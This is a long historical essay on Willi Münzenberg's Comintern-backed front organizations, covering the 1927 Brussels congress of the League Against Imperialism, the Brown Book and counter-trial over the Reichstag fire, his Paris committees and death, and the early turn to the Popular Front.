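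| Item in Piatnitsky's budget | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Delegations from South Africa, America, Ceylon and the Sudan | 4,700 |
| Their return journeys | 3,000 |
| Committee in Defence of the Negro Race, Paris | 750 |
| Perhimpunan Indonesia, a student nationalist group in the Netherlands | 500 |
| League staff and ten intellectuals | 1,125 |
| Telegrams to delegations and from the communist fraction | 1,600 |
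| Press telegrams | 700 |
| Printing, offices, extra staff and hire of the hall | 1,150 |

These items add up to $100 less than his total. About two thirds of the money went to bringing delegations to Brussels. Several German intellectuals were to get $150 each and 15 marks a day, but only if they attended. The Comintern's Political Secretariat approved the budget on 26 January, and Heimo wrote to Münzenberg about it the same day. Münzenberg was to collect part of the money in person at a meeting of the fraction in Brussels on 7 February. That day he reported that he was still $5,000 short.

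The Comintern had much less success controlling the date. On 5 January the Political Secretariat adopted a resolution postponing the congress until June, so that Roy's commission could prepare it properly. But the league had already sent invitations for 10 February, without waiting for permission from either Moscow or the Belgian government. Münzenberg protested repeatedly by letter. By mid-January David Petrovsky, a Comintern representative who had come from London to help, thought it was too late to postpone. The Political Secretariat then asked whether the congress could at least move to another city, and Münzenberg refused. Because he controlled the invitations and the list of delegates, he could force Moscow to choose between going ahead and a public embarrassment.

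The Belgian foreign minister, Emile Vandervelde, was a prominent socialist who had long criticized Belgian rule in the Congo. This made it awkward for him to refuse, but he set conditions of his own. Gibarti had to promise that the congress would not attack Belgian colonialism. The congress kept the promise, and none of the sixteen items on its agenda, which ranged from Korea to German colonial ambitions, dealt with the Congo. Gibarti also had to supply the name and political affiliation of every delegate, and the ministry passed this list to the Belgian security service. Delegates who risked arrest at home presumably did not know that the organizers had handed over their names.

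Communists gave George Lansbury, a popular British Labour politician, a leading part in the congress more than seven months before it opened. On 24 June 1926 Münzenberg proposed to Roy that Lansbury should help lead it with Edo Fimmen, a Dutch trade union leader and old friend of Münzenberg's. The ECCI's secretariat listed both men as speakers in its secret instructions of 2 July, and the league printed their names on its public agenda in September. At Brussels the delegates elected Lansbury chairman of the new League and Fimmen his deputy. The 1926 letters mention Lansbury only in connection with the congress, so this evidence does not prove that Moscow had picked him as chairman in advance. When he got home, Lansbury wrote in *Labour Weekly* that the movement was not "directed from Moscow" and praised the congress for its spontaneity.

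The political texts were poorly prepared by comparison. Bukharin and Kuusinen were supposed to write the resolutions but never did. A few days before the opening, the KPD summoned Karl August Wittfogel, a China scholar in Frankfurt, to Berlin, where an unnamed man from Moscow told him to write the main political resolution. Wittfogel tried with a friend's help and gave up. The man took him to Brussels anyway, to help guard a suitcase of secret papers. The ECCI finally told its delegation to draft the resolutions on the spot.

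### The congress at the Palais d'Egmont

The congress opened on 10 February 1927. Links' *The League Against Imperialism (1927-37)* gives the usual figures of 174 delegates from 134 organizations in 34 countries. Münzenberg told the congress that 104 of the delegates represented colonial countries, but the credentials committee's table supports this only if one counts emigrants who came with European delegations. It lists 90 delegates under European countries, 15 under the United States and Latin America, and 69 under Asia, Africa and the French colonies, including one from Japan. Most of the colonial delegates lived in Europe. At least some of the 25 delegates listed under China, for example, were students or party representatives already living in Europe. The British ambassador reported that many delegates seemed to be foreigners resident in Belgium.

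The meeting could still overwhelm people who had faced colonial rule alone. Josiah Gumede, a leader of the African National Congress, travelled from Cape Town to attend and then went on to Berlin. A Swiss WIR worker who stood beside him at a meeting there remembered his eyes filling with tears, and thought it was the first time Gumede had stood as an equal among people of all races.

The organizers helped create some of the emotion. When Fenner Brockway, general secretary of Britain's Independent Labour Party (ILP), went up to speak, Münzenberg whispered to him to end with a declaration of unity with the Chinese workers. As Brockway did so, a Chinese delegate held out his hand, and the audience stood and roared. Brockway later told the story himself and admired Münzenberg's sense of drama.

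A small bureau of communists secretly ran the congress. Its leader, Sen Katayama, was a veteran Japanese socialist who had become a communist, but he appeared in public as a delegate of the Japanese labour movement. He reported confidentially to Moscow that the bureau had "discussed and decided" everything beforehand, and that the presidium or a commission then carried out its decisions. He had also invited important delegates to dinner so that the communists could get to know them, and after the guests left, the bureau discussed how to use them. He was pleased that nobody outside the bureau had known it existed.

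Münzenberg's report, written during the congress, is less categorical. He told the ECCI that a few important colonial delegates, including Nehru, had realized that communists were working behind the scenes. They had not complained, he thought, because they were grateful that somebody had organized the congress. Both men were reporting success to their superiors, so neither is an ideal witness. Their accounts are compatible, because a delegate could notice the communists without knowing that a bureau had settled the decisions in advance.

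Some texts came from outside the communist movement. Richard Moore, an American communist who also represented Marcus Garvey's Universal Negro Improvement Association, introduced the resolution on the oppression of black people. According to Petersson, it was a copy of one that the association had adopted in New York the previous August. The organizers lacked resolutions of their own, which must have made it easier for delegates to get theirs adopted.

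### Nehru, Einstein and Baldwin

Nehru heard about the Brussels congress while visiting Berlin and asked the Indian National Congress to send him as its delegate. It agreed and paid his expenses, so he did not depend on Piatnitsky's budget. Roy's commission had worried that the Brussels congress would be ideologically confused, but it relaxed when it heard that Nehru was coming. Gandhi had turned down an invitation the year before because he thought the league's methods were incompatible with his own. Nehru noticed the communists at Brussels and assumed they represented trade unions and similar bodies. He was curious about them and asked Münzenberg whether he could meet some "Russian comrades".

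Einstein's secretary attended the Rathauskeller meeting in 1926, and Einstein sent the congress a message of greeting, which the organizers printed in a pamphlet for the delegates. They then made him honorary president. He was purely a sponsor and, as far as the documents show, took no part in the League's decisions.

The invitation listed Roger Baldwin as one of the congress's official organizers, and he became a substitute member of the League's executive. He had conducted an inquiry into the Friends of Soviet Russia in 1922, so he could hardly have been naive about communist organizations. His membership suggests that some non-communists knew roughly who they were dealing with and thought the cause justified working with them. Lansbury, by contrast, believed he was leading an independent movement.

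### How the League worked and who found out

After the Brussels congress, the League's International Secretariat stayed in Berlin. Petersson told Nadi (2017), in *Willi Münzenberg, the League Against imperialism, and the Comintern*, that it relayed the Comintern's instructions to the national sections and affiliated organizations and forwarded their reports to Moscow. Comintern headquarters made all important decisions about money and staff. A member of the British section could therefore write to Berlin about conditions in Egypt without realizing that the letter was useful to anyone beyond the secretariat.

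Governments had a good idea of this from the start. British officials were intercepting the organizers' letters in 1926, and that December the Colonial Office described the league in Berlin as "an offspring" of WIR. The German foreign ministry had an informant among the league's members. But the members got no warning from police files, and the authorities had reasons to keep what they knew secret.

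The Labour and Socialist International, to which most of Europe's social democratic parties belonged, publicly exposed the League. Its secretary, the Austrian socialist Friedrich Adler, had warned his parties against WIR in 1924, calling it a communist institution working under the cloak of the united front. Two years later Münzenberg's league against colonial oppression nevertheless listed Adler as an executive member. He is unlikely to have joined willingly. After the Brussels congress he opened an investigation into the League's history and political ties. In October 1927 he concluded that it was closely linked to the Comintern, and the socialist International prohibited its member parties from joining.

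Adler was right about this, as the Moscow archive later confirmed. But the ban gave socialists who cared about the colonies no alternative organization to join. The Comintern had been able to present the League as the only international body of its kind partly because the socialists had done so little. The ban seriously damaged the League. Lansbury soon gave up the chair, and in Petersson's account the League lost contact with much of the European left that had attended the Brussels congress.

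### China, Frankfurt and the break with allies

By then the League had also lost its most important colonial partner. The Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalist party, had been allied with the communists, and Münzenberg had boasted at Brussels that its delegation was "entirely" under communist influence. Two months later, in April 1927, the Kuomintang's military leader, Chiang Kai-shek, turned on the communists in Shanghai and had many of them killed. Münzenberg addressed the changed situation in *On the Eve of the Second Brussels Conference* (1927), before the League's leadership met again that December. The divisions that had existed among the League's members from the beginning had grown worse.

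Communist International's *The Last Session of the League Against Imperialism* (1929) says that nationalists and left-wing socialists were most enthusiastic about the League while the Chinese nationalist army was marching victoriously on Shanghai, and that their sympathy "swiftly died away" once the revolution became a conflict between classes. This is partly an excuse, as it omits Adler's ban and therefore the possibility that socialists had left because they found out who ran the League. But it shows how the Comintern saw its remaining allies by March 1929. If nationalists and socialists were bound to desert as soon as a revolution became serious, the Comintern had little reason to be patient with them.

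The Third Period line turned this suspicion into policy. James Maxton, the leader of the ILP, was the League's chairman when it held its second congress at Frankfurt in July 1929. A Labour government had just taken office in Britain and was responsible for ruling India. The communists attacked Labour and the ILP, and demanded that Maxton denounce them too. He was a persistent critic of Labour's leaders, but he refused to denounce the two parties on the communists' terms, and that autumn the League's British section expelled him.

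This made little sense for an organization meant to be a neutral intermediary. The socialists most hostile to communism had already obeyed Adler and left, and Maxton was the best known of those who had stayed in spite of the ban. In 1926 the Comintern had wanted people like him in front because they were not communists, but by 1929 it was attacking them for not being communists. Petersson told Nadi that the Comintern had also feared the League might become an independent anti-imperialist International. A chairman with his own following would have made that more likely.

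Nehru's break with the League took longer. In December 1929 he presided over the session at which the Indian National Congress adopted complete independence as its goal, which the League had already wanted. But Congress leaders, including Nehru, had recently shown some willingness to negotiate with the British viceroy, and the League's secretariat attacked them for it. Cooperation between the two organizations broke down in early 1930. In 1931 the League expelled Nehru over his part in a truce between Congress and the government of India. He later admitted that the League had been provoked, but thought it could have given him a chance to explain himself.

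The League had lost most of its influence before Hitler closed its Berlin office in 1933. The secretariat moved to Paris and then to London, where Reginald Bridgeman, a former British diplomat who had attended the Brussels congress, ran it until the League dissolved in 1937.

### What outlived the League

In April 1955 President Sukarno of Indonesia opened a conference of 29 Asian and African countries at Bandung. He recalled the Brussels congress, where some of the delegates had met and "found new strength in their fight for independence". They had gathered in Europe, he said, "not by choice, but by necessity". Petersson objects that the congress resulted from careful planning by Münzenberg and the Comintern, not from necessity. But Sukarno was explaining why they met in Europe. Whoever paid for the congress, colonial governments would not have allowed it in the delegates' home countries.

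Louro (2018), in *A “Real” League of Nations*, argues that the Brussels congress led Nehru to see resistance to colonialism as a struggle that extended beyond India and even the British Empire. When Nehru visited Britain in late 1935, he met Krishna Menon, a campaigner for Indian independence who was already in contact with Bridgeman and the League. Menon became one of Nehru's closest political allies. Bridgeman founded a Colonial Information Bureau the year the League dissolved. None of this shows that the League brought independence any closer. Petersson does not think it produced any new ideas about colonialism or racism, and describes it mainly as a source of experience and connections, and later of nostalgia.

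Anti-colonial activists pursued their own aims through the League, so it is too simple to conclude that the Comintern used them. Chinese activists had asked for a congress before Münzenberg proposed one to Moscow. Nehru attended the congress that followed at his own party's expense, knowing that communists were involved, and made friendships that outlasted the League. The Comintern paid most of the colonial delegates' travel costs and decided who worked in the League's office, but within about four years it had lost the support of the Chinese nationalists, the Indian National Congress and the British left.

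Others fared worse. Lansbury publicly vouched for the League's independence when it was not independent, and Gibarti made an agreement on the delegates' behalf that kept them from condemning Belgian rule in the Congo. Nehru had noticed the communists' involvement, so he could weigh their help against its drawbacks, but he too could judge only the part of the arrangement he knew about.

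## The Reichstag fire campaign and Münzenberg's Paris committees, 1933–1940

On the evening of 27 February 1933 a fire destroyed the debating chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament in Berlin. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks, and Germans were due to vote in six days. The police found a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside the building, and he confessed to setting the fire. Hermann Göring, the Nazi who controlled the Prussian police, called the fire the signal for a communist rising. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that ended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and the police and the Nazi stormtroopers (SA) arrested thousands of communists and other opponents.

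Münzenberg escaped over the border that night and went on to Paris. There the writer Henri Barbusse, who had sponsored the famine appeal of 1921, helped him get asylum, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Willi Münzenberg*. He had lost most of his newspapers and companies, but his staff had saved some money from his Berlin publishing house. He used the money to start a new publishing house, Éditions du Carrefour, which published about a hundred books in the next three years. The AIZ, his illustrated weekly, moved to Prague, where its print run never exceeded 12,000 copies.

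### The relief committee and its sponsors

The main organization behind Münzenberg's campaigns was the Committee for the Relief of the Victims of German Fascism. Many others followed, among them a women's congress against war and fascism, a home for refugee children and, later, committees for Spain. Gruber's *Willi Münzenberg* describes the same pattern in all of them. Prominent non-communists sponsored them, their members and representatives came from several countries, and national and local branches did the work, which was publicity and fundraising.

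Lord Marley, a Labour peer who had been a junior war minister, chaired the relief committee. The organizers also named Albert Einstein as its head without his consent (Rabinbach, *Staging Antifascism*, 2008). Otto Katz, a Czech communist who had worked for WIR in Moscow, ran the committee from day to day. Former colleagues and the FBI believed that Katz was a Soviet agent, but no direct evidence has appeared that he worked for the Soviet secret police.

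In Britain the committee's two secretaries were Isobel Brown, a long-standing Communist Party official who was also secretary of the British WIR, and Dorothy Woodman, a close friend of the editor of the *New Statesman*. Ellen Wilkinson, later a Labour minister, was treasurer. These names come from Kendall's *The Communist International and the Turn from ‘Social-Fascism’ to the Popular Front* (2001), which is hostile to everyone involved but has detailed references. By the end of 1933 the committee's speakers included the Labour MP Stafford Cripps and James Maxton, whom communists had driven out of the League Against Imperialism four years earlier.

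Münzenberg cleared his plans with the Comintern's political secretariat in April 1933 and went to Moscow that summer to settle the details. An internal Comintern memorandum called for modern propaganda techniques and emphasized winning over public opinion. But Stalin still hoped to keep good relations with Germany, and the Comintern gave the project little money. Just before the trial of the alleged arsonists, Béla Kun, the head of the Comintern's propaganda section, complained to Piatnitsky that he did not even have a room for the project. Rabinbach argues that Münzenberg was also trying to persuade his own superiors that an alliance against fascism was worth having.

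In June 1933 Münzenberg's organizers held an anti-fascist congress at the Salle Pleyel, a Paris concert hall, where people said to have come from Germany wore masks to hide their identities from the Gestapo. Stewards beat up an Italian anti-fascist journalist, Alfonso Leonetti, and threw him out as a "social-fascist", the Comintern's Third Period term for a social democrat. At the end of the year the Comintern's executive committee (ECCI) reaffirmed its policy of treating social democrats as fascists. Marley and Wilkinson were therefore lending their names to a campaign run by communists whose International still officially regarded the Labour Party as a branch of fascism.

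### The Brown Book

In August 1933 Carrefour published *The Brown Book of the Reichstag Fire and Hitler Terror*. The book was meant to prove that the Nazis had burned the Reichstag themselves and to document what they had done since. Lord Marley wrote the foreword, and John Heartfield's cover showed Göring as a butcher with an axe in front of the burning building.

Münzenberg reasoned that leading Nazis must have planned the fire because only the Nazis could benefit from it. According to the book, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, devised the plot, and an SA squad under Edmund Heines entered the Reichstag through a tunnel from Göring's official residence, then left van der Lubbe behind to take the blame. The British historian Richard Evans, in *The Conspiracists*, counts ninety pages of supposed documentation for this story.

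| Claim in the Brown Book | What later research has made of it |
|---|---|
| The Nazis tortured prisoners and persecuted Jews and trade unionists | True. Evans considers the victims' accounts undoubtedly genuine |
| The four communists accused of the fire were innocent | The prosecution could not prove otherwise, even in a German court |
| The arsonists used the tunnel | No evidence. Steam pipes and locked doors made it almost impassable |
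| Ernst Oberfohren, a leading conservative, left a memorandum exposing the plot | A forgery |
| Van der Lubbe was a lover of the SA leader Ernst Röhm | No reliable evidence |
| The Nazis killed several people because they knew about the plot | Some of them were murdered, but nobody has shown that the fire was the reason |

Historians disagree about how deliberate the inventions were. Kendall, relying partly on a French book of 1953, writes that Katz searched Germany and the Netherlands for evidence to discredit van der Lubbe and made it up when he found none. A. J. P. Taylor was more forgiving. In his introduction to Tobias's *The Reichstag Fire* (1964), he thought that many of those who manufactured evidence had done so in good faith, because they were sure that the Nazis had burned the Reichstag and treated their own guesses about the method as facts. Both accounts may be true of different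 people on the staff, but good faith hardly explains the forged memorandum.

Readers had good reason to trust the book, because much of what it said about Nazi violence was true and many people already suspected the Nazis of the fire. The Austrian writer Stefan Zweig wrote to a friend on 20 August that even in Germany nobody disputed who the real arsonists were. The newspaper of the exiled German Social Democrats, who had no reason to help Münzenberg, praised the book's factual content and agreed with its conclusions. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's review, *Who Set Fire to the Reichstag?*, advised Americans to buy it with the money they saved by not buying Hitler's book. Rabinbach adds that the conspiracy story suited the German communists, because it let them explain their defeat without mentioning how unprepared they had been or how many Germans had voted for Hitler.

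Nobody knows how many copies the Brown Book sold. Arthur Koestler, a novelist who worked for Münzenberg at the time, later wrote that it had circulated in "millions of copies" within a few weeks. Gruber lowers this to 600,000 copies in 23 languages by 1935, of which 15,000 reached Germany inside the covers of cheap editions of the classics. But Gruber took these numbers from the AIZ, which Münzenberg owned. Rabinbach found a figure of half a million in the files of Münzenberg's organization and thinks even this is probably too high. European History Online's *The Brown Book of the Reichstag Fire and Hitler Terror* gives 135,000, which may cover only some of the editions.

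The book's authors quarrelled for years over who had written it. Katz's main rival was Alexander Abusch, another communist editor, who later held office in East Germany. In 1952 the Czechoslovak communists tried Katz for treason and hanged him. He had told his interrogator in Prague that Abusch was his co-editor, but insisted that his own efforts had got the book finished.

### The London counter-trial

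The German authorities charged four communists along with van der Lubbe: Ernst Torgler, who had led the party's deputies in the Reichstag, and three Bulgarian exiles, Blagoi Popov, Vasil Tanev and Georgi Dimitrov. The police did not realize that Dimitrov was the head of the Comintern's West European Bureau. Goebbels hoped that a long trial would bore the foreign press, while Göring wanted a quick one. The prosecutors took until September to prepare the case. Slijper (2026) shows in *Het bedrog van de Rijksdagbrand (2)* that Münzenberg's side used the time well.

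In April the relief committee had set up a commission of inquiry of lawyers and politicians. Its chairman was D. N. Pritt, a British barrister whom Kendall calls blindly pro-Soviet. The other members included Georg Branting, the son of a Swedish prime minister; Arthur Garfield Hays, who had defended Sacco and Vanzetti in America; and the French lawyer Vincent de Moro-Giafferi. Others came from the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Italy. By the end of the summer the commission had taken statements from more than a hundred witnesses.

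That June the French writer Romain Rolland wrote to the German embassy in Paris that he had information proving the Bulgarians innocent. The chief prosecutor, Karl Werner, replied in August that the German courts would be most grateful to see it, and newspapers all over Europe printed his letter. Refusing outright would have made it look as if Rolland had nothing, so after consulting Branting he answered that the commission would send its documents once Germany guaranteed a free defence and a public trial. Branting added nine conditions, each of which pointed to a fault in the coming trial. They included a free choice of lawyers, full access to the files and safety for witnesses.

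The counter-trial opened on 14 September in the rooms of the Law Society in London. Over five days the commission heard some thirty witnesses and experts, including Torgler's son and a sister of Dimitrov's. Kendall hints that Münzenberg may have invented the sister but offers no evidence. Two leading Social Democrats, Rudolf Breitscheid and Paul Hertz, testified on behalf of communists who had been denouncing their party for years. The press coverage was so favourable that the German government asked the British government to halt the proceedings, without success.

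On 20 September, the day before the trial began in Leipzig, the commission announced that it had found no connection between the German Communist Party and the fire, and that Nazi leaders had in all likelihood directed the arson. The first conclusion has held up well, but the second depended on much the same material as the Brown Book. The organizers had supplied most of the evidence, and the commission's members could not visit the building or question any of the Nazis they implicated. Nothing suggests that the members knew some of the evidence was false.

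### Who set the fire

For some years after the war, most historians agreed with the commission that the Nazis were responsible. Then Fritz Tobias, a West German civil servant, argued in *Der Spiegel* in 1959–60 that van der Lubbe had acted alone. According to Udo Grashoff, writing for Thuringia's civic education agency, the first police inquiry had reached the same conclusion in 1933, which annoyed Göring. In 1964 Hans Mommsen, a historian at the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, supported Tobias, and most historians came to agree.

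Evans finds the case for a single arsonist convincing. Van der Lubbe had already tried to burn other public buildings in protest against mass unemployment, and he never changed his story through many hours of interrogation. Investigators found no traces of flammable liquid. The Nazis also planted no evidence against the communists, which Evans thinks they would have done if they had planned the fire. They did plant evidence when they faked a Polish attack on a radio station in 1939. Goebbels never mentioned planning the fire in his diary, though he recorded far worse crimes there.

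The main challenge has come from the American historian Benjamin Carter Hett in *Burning the Reichstag* (2014). Hett argues that one man with poor eyesight and a few firelighters could not have set such a blaze in under twenty minutes, and suspects that an SA unit had prepared the chamber. Nathans (2017), in *The Reichstag Fire and the Politics of History*, finds the circumstantial evidence strong and reports that, after Hett's book came out, archivists discovered a 1963 memorandum from Tobias to his superiors. In it Tobias said he had begun his research at the request of senior officials, to examine accusations against a police official with a Nazi past, although he had always said in public that he only wanted the truth. Hett also believes that Tobias blackmailed the director of the Munich institute. Nathans thinks Hett proved only that Tobias considered it, and Kreller (2024) goes further,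 calling the blackmail a myth in the title, *Mythos Erpressung*.

New evidence has not settled the question. In 2019 German newspapers published a 1955 affidavit by a former SA man, Hans-Martin Lennings, which The Local's *Ex-Nazi testimony casts 'fresh doubt' on 1933 Reichstag blaze* (2019) reported as clearing van der Lubbe. Lennings states that he and other SA men protested against the arrest because they were sure van der Lubbe could not have set the fire. He made the statement 22 years later, when most of those who could have confirmed it were dead. Scientists who examined van der Lubbe's remains in 2023 found no sign that the Nazis had drugged him for the trial, but after ninety years the remains were too decayed to rule it out, according to Wikipedia's *Marinus van der Lubbe*.

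Most historians still think that van der Lubbe acted alone. Even if Hett turns out to be right that the SA was involved, the Brown Book did not have the evidence to show this in 1933, and its claim to have proof was mistaken or dishonest.

### Why the court acquitted the communists

In December 1933 the Leipzig judges sentenced van der Lubbe to death and acquitted the other four defendants. Gruber credits Münzenberg and writes that the court gave way to international opinion. Slijper (2026), in *Het bedrog van de Rijksdagbrand (3)*, also thinks the efforts in Paris and London worked. The campaign certainly influenced the proceedings. As Rabinbach describes, the court called scores of witnesses, including Göring and Goebbels, simply to answer the Brown Book, which Goebbels called "the sixth defendant". It also travelled to Berlin so that van der Lubbe could show how he had lit the fire.

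The judges' reasons do not fit Gruber's explanation so well. They did not accept that the Nazis had started the fire. German History in Documents and Images' *Before the Reich Court in Leipzig* records that the court still described the fire as part of a communist plot, and acquitted the four because it could not prove their part in it. Evans and Nathans attribute the acquittals to the weakness of the case. The presiding judge was a conservative but not a Nazi, and the regime did not yet fully control the courts. Hitler was furious and soon created special courts that would give him the verdicts he wanted.

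Kendall offers a third explanation. He believes that the Soviet and German governments had secretly agreed on Dimitrov's release before the trial ended, and that this was why Dimitrov dared to be so bold in court. His evidence is mostly the word of former communists such as Koestler and Ruth Fischer, and that Dimitrov's jailers let him read Goethe and Shakespeare, but they also kept him in handcuffs and took his spectacles away for a month. A deal is hard to reconcile with Hitler's anger at the verdict, and it would not have required the judges to acquit Torgler, whom the Nazis kept in custody until 1935. Negotiations are a much better explanation for what happened after the trial. The Soviet Union gave the three Bulgarians citizenship in February 1934, and the Germans put them on a plane to Moscow twelve days later.

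The lack of evidence was therefore probably the main reason for the acquittals. Münzenberg's campaign made that lack much harder to hide, because foreign reporters arrived in Leipzig already knowing the weak points of the prosecution's case. The campaign may also have discouraged the Nazis from keeping Dimitrov in prison, but nobody can separate its effect from the effect of Soviet diplomacy.

Münzenberg's committee for the victims of German fascism left van der Lubbe out of its defence campaign and spread stories about his sex life. The London commission accepted that he was guilty. Dimitrov, in his closing speech, called him a "miserable Faust" and asked the court to convict him. Van der Lubbe had refused throughout to incriminate the communists, although doing so might have saved his life. The Nazis beheaded him on 10 January 1934 under a law passed after the fire. Germany's federal prosecutor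 overturned his conviction in 2008, as DW's *Legal Ruling* (2008) reported.

The relief committee next campaigned for Ernst Thälmann, the imprisoned leader of the German communists. Marley toured the United States for him in early 1934, and Münzenberg followed in July with the Labour MP Aneurin Bevan and Kurt Rosenfeld, a former Prussian justice minister. When he arrived in New York, Münzenberg announced that he had just heard Thälmann would soon be tried in secret. The campaign made Thälmann famous, but the Nazis never released him.

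### The Labour Party's warning

In 1933 the British Labour Party published *The communist solar system*, a 23-page pamphlet on communist front organizations. Its title took up Kuusinen's metaphor of 1926. The pamphlet examined about thirteen bodies, including WIR, the League Against Imperialism, the Friends of the Soviet Union, the National Unemployed Workers' Movement, the League of Militant Atheists and the Relief Committee for the Victims of Fascism.

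These bodies had little in common except their communist connections. A trade unionist in the Minority Movement would almost certainly have known that communists led it, but someone who gave money for refugees after hearing Lord Marley speak was less likely to think about the party. Such a donor would have learned something new from the pamphlet, if it reached them.

Marley and Wilkinson belonged to the party that had issued the warning, but both were still among the relief committee's speakers in May 1934, and Bevan had joined them by then. It is unclear whether they answered the pamphlet in public. They almost certainly knew about the communists' involvement by that time, since one of the committee's two secretaries was a known Communist Party official. Perhaps they thought the refugees' needs mattered more, or that Labour was doing too little against Hitler.

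### The committee at the Hotel Lutetia

Münzenberg had more trouble bringing the German exiles together. The Social Democrats remembered that communists had treated them as the main enemy until Hitler took power. In 1933 Münzenberg tried to win over their members without their leaders, and failed. In 1935 he gathered communists, Social Democrats and independent writers at the Hotel Lutetia in Paris to form a committee for a German popular front. The novelist Heinrich Mann became its chairman.

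Unlike the relief committee, this was an open alliance, in which communists took part openly as communists. Breitscheid signed one of the committee's appeals to the German people for the Social Democrats, Walter Ulbricht for the communists and Willy Brandt, a future West German chancellor, for a small left-wing socialist party. The Social Democratic leaders in Prague, however, never trusted Münzenberg. He wanted the parties to put off settling their differences until Hitler had fallen, but he also wrote in 1936 that the new government would briefly need a "far-reaching dictatorship", which is unlikely to have reassured them.

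About 300 people attended the committee's congress in Paris in April 1937. By then Ulbricht, who would later rule East Germany, was working against Münzenberg. According to Gruber, Ulbricht set the groups against one another and tried to put the Communist Party in charge. Münzenberg complained that some groups confused the popular front with their own organization. That October the non-communist groups wrote to the party's Central Committee to resist a takeover, but failed. The exiles came to regard the popular front organizations as communist bodies under another name, and most of the non-communists gradually left.

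Much of this story comes from people close to Münzenberg. Gruber relied on Münzenberg's partner Babette Gross, his sister-in-law, and his former editor Kurt Kersten, who all had reason to blame Ulbricht. But the non-communists' letters of October 1937 support them on the main point. A secret core could direct the relief committee because most of the committee's supporters had no political organization of their own to defend. The political partners at the Lutetia each had one, and they could see what Ulbricht was doing and leave, although they couldn't stop him.

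### Münzenberg's expulsion and death

Meanwhile, Münzenberg was losing his standing in Moscow. The Comintern summoned him there in late 1936, shortly after the first of Stalin's show trials. Investigators questioned him about lax security in Paris, particularly a typist they accused of spying for Franco, and about his refusal to explain his contacts to the German party. They let him off with a reprimand, but the ECCI ordered him to stay and run its propaganda department. He persuaded his superiors that he first had to finish his work for the Spanish Republic, but got his passport back only after the Italian communist Palmiro Togliatti stepped in.

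Early in 1937 Münzenberg handed his Paris organizations over to Bohumír Šmeral, a reliable Comintern official. Münzenberg promised to return to Moscow but never did. Louis Fischer, an American journalist who knew him well, recalled that he often talked about the order to return and feared sharing the fate of Bukharin, who had once approved his plans for the Brussels congress.

Within about a year Münzenberg had built a new network without Comintern money. Its weekly paper, *Die Zukunft* ("The Future"), published Thomas Mann, Nehru, the Labour leader Clement Attlee and the Conservative MP Harold Macmillan. A Franco-German union under the former French prime minister Édouard Herriot attracted members of parliament and professors. The Comintern had kept the old organizations, but many sponsors followed Münzenberg, evidently because they trusted him personally.

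The German Resistance Memorial Center dates Münzenberg's break with the party to 1938, and the communist press announced his expulsion in April 1939. The party accused him of conspiring with Trotskyists and of refusing to submit his propaganda to its discipline. Gruber thinks some of the charges were fair from the party's point of view. Münzenberg had come to treat the fight against fascism as a goal in itself, whereas the Comintern treated it as a way to protect the Soviet Union. The independence that had made him so useful also gave him years of daily contact with non-communists, far from Moscow's supervision. He wrote "You, Stalin, are the traitor" in *Die Zukunft*, attacking the pact that Stalin made with Hitler in August 1939.

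The French interned Münzenberg as a German in May 1940 and put him in a work company near Lyon. As the German army approached, the company fled south and broke up. On 21 June he left his companions to look for a car, hoping to reach the camp where Gross was held, though according to other accounts he was heading for Switzerland. That October his body was found in a wood with a wire around the neck. Evans thinks that one of Stalin's agents probably killed him. Gruber rules out suicide but considers the Gestapo just as possible a culprit. Kersten, who looked into the case after the war, found that the French authorities had destroyed the few surviving records in 1950.

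## The Popular Front line of 1935 and the French coalition

In October 1933, a few weeks after the counter-trial in London, an editorial in the British journal *Communist Review* warned workers not to think the French and British governments peace-loving just because they still had parliaments. It pointed out that French troops were fighting in Morocco and British aircraft were bombing tribesmen on the Indian frontier (quoted in Redman 1957). Less than two years later, French communists were defending their government's rearmament, and the Comintern was telling its parties to seek alliances with socialists and liberals.

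Hitler had destroyed the Comintern's strongest party in the West. McDermott and Agnew count 72 parties at an ECCI meeting in late 1933, only 16 of them fully legal at home (*Popular Front and Stalinist Terror*). The French and Czechoslovak parties, with barely 30,000 members, were now the largest apart from the Soviet and Chinese ones.

The Comintern was slow to react. In February 1933 the socialist International proposed talks on a non-aggression pact. The ECCI replied on 5 March, hours before the Nazis outlawed the German party, and still called socialist policy the chief obstacle to unity. In April the French leader Maurice Thorez and his Czechoslovak colleague Klement Gottwald telegraphed Moscow to urge talks. The ECCI refused and, on Stalin's instructions, told all parties to step up their attacks on the socialists.

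That December the ECCI publicly approved the German communists' record. In private, according to Haslam's *The Comintern and the Origins of the Popular Front 1934–1935*, Piatnitsky had to tell a small commission that the Soviet leadership more or less blamed the German communists for Hitler's rise. He was nervous and plainly disliked the message.

### Paris, February 1934

On 6 February 1934 a far-right demonstration in Paris against the government of Édouard Daladier turned violent, and several people died. Daladier was a member of the Radicals, a moderate party of small farmers, shopkeepers and officials. Six days later socialist and communist workers joined in a general strike, which many communists had supported before their leaders did. On the same day Austrian social democrats took up arms against the dictatorship of Engelbert Dollfuss. They lost, but their resistance made it harder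 for communists to call social democrats allies of fascism.

Local communists began joining anti-fascist committees with socialists. Jacques Doriot, the communist mayor of Saint-Denis, supported the committees and defied an order to disband them. Thorez owed his post to the Comintern and worked under its agent in Paris, Eugen Fried, so he kept to the old line.

Dimitrov arrived in Moscow from his German prison at the end of February. Stalin met him in March and April and proposed that he lead the Comintern. On 2 May he told Dimitrov to choose for himself what to say and write, as long as he never blamed Stalin for the failures of the Third Period. Dimitrov then turned to the quarrel in France. The Comintern had summoned both Thorez and Doriot, but only Thorez came. On 11 May Dimitrov told him that the walls between communist and social democratic workers had to come down.

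Thorez seems to have hesitated, but by late June he was promoting the new policy at a party conference. The same conference recommended expelling Doriot, although the party had just adopted much of what he wanted. In July the communist and socialist parties signed a pact for joint action against fascism.

### Moscow, Dimitrov or Thorez

Much of the dispute over who started the Popular Front comes from treating several decisions as one. The first was the pact with the socialists, and the evidence suggests that Dimitrov initiated it. He had to push Thorez towards it, though he drew his main argument from the French strike, which had shown that joint action worked.

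Dimitrov had not yet convinced Stalin. In a letter of 1 July 1934 he asked whether it was right to describe social democracy wholesale as "social fascism". Stalin wrote in the margin that it was right about the leaders. Dimitrov also asked whether social democracy was the main support of the bourgeoisie everywhere. "In Persia, of course not," Stalin wrote, but in the principal capitalist countries it was. Among the Comintern's other leaders, Kuusinen supported Dimitrov, while Piatnitsky and Béla Kun opposed him.

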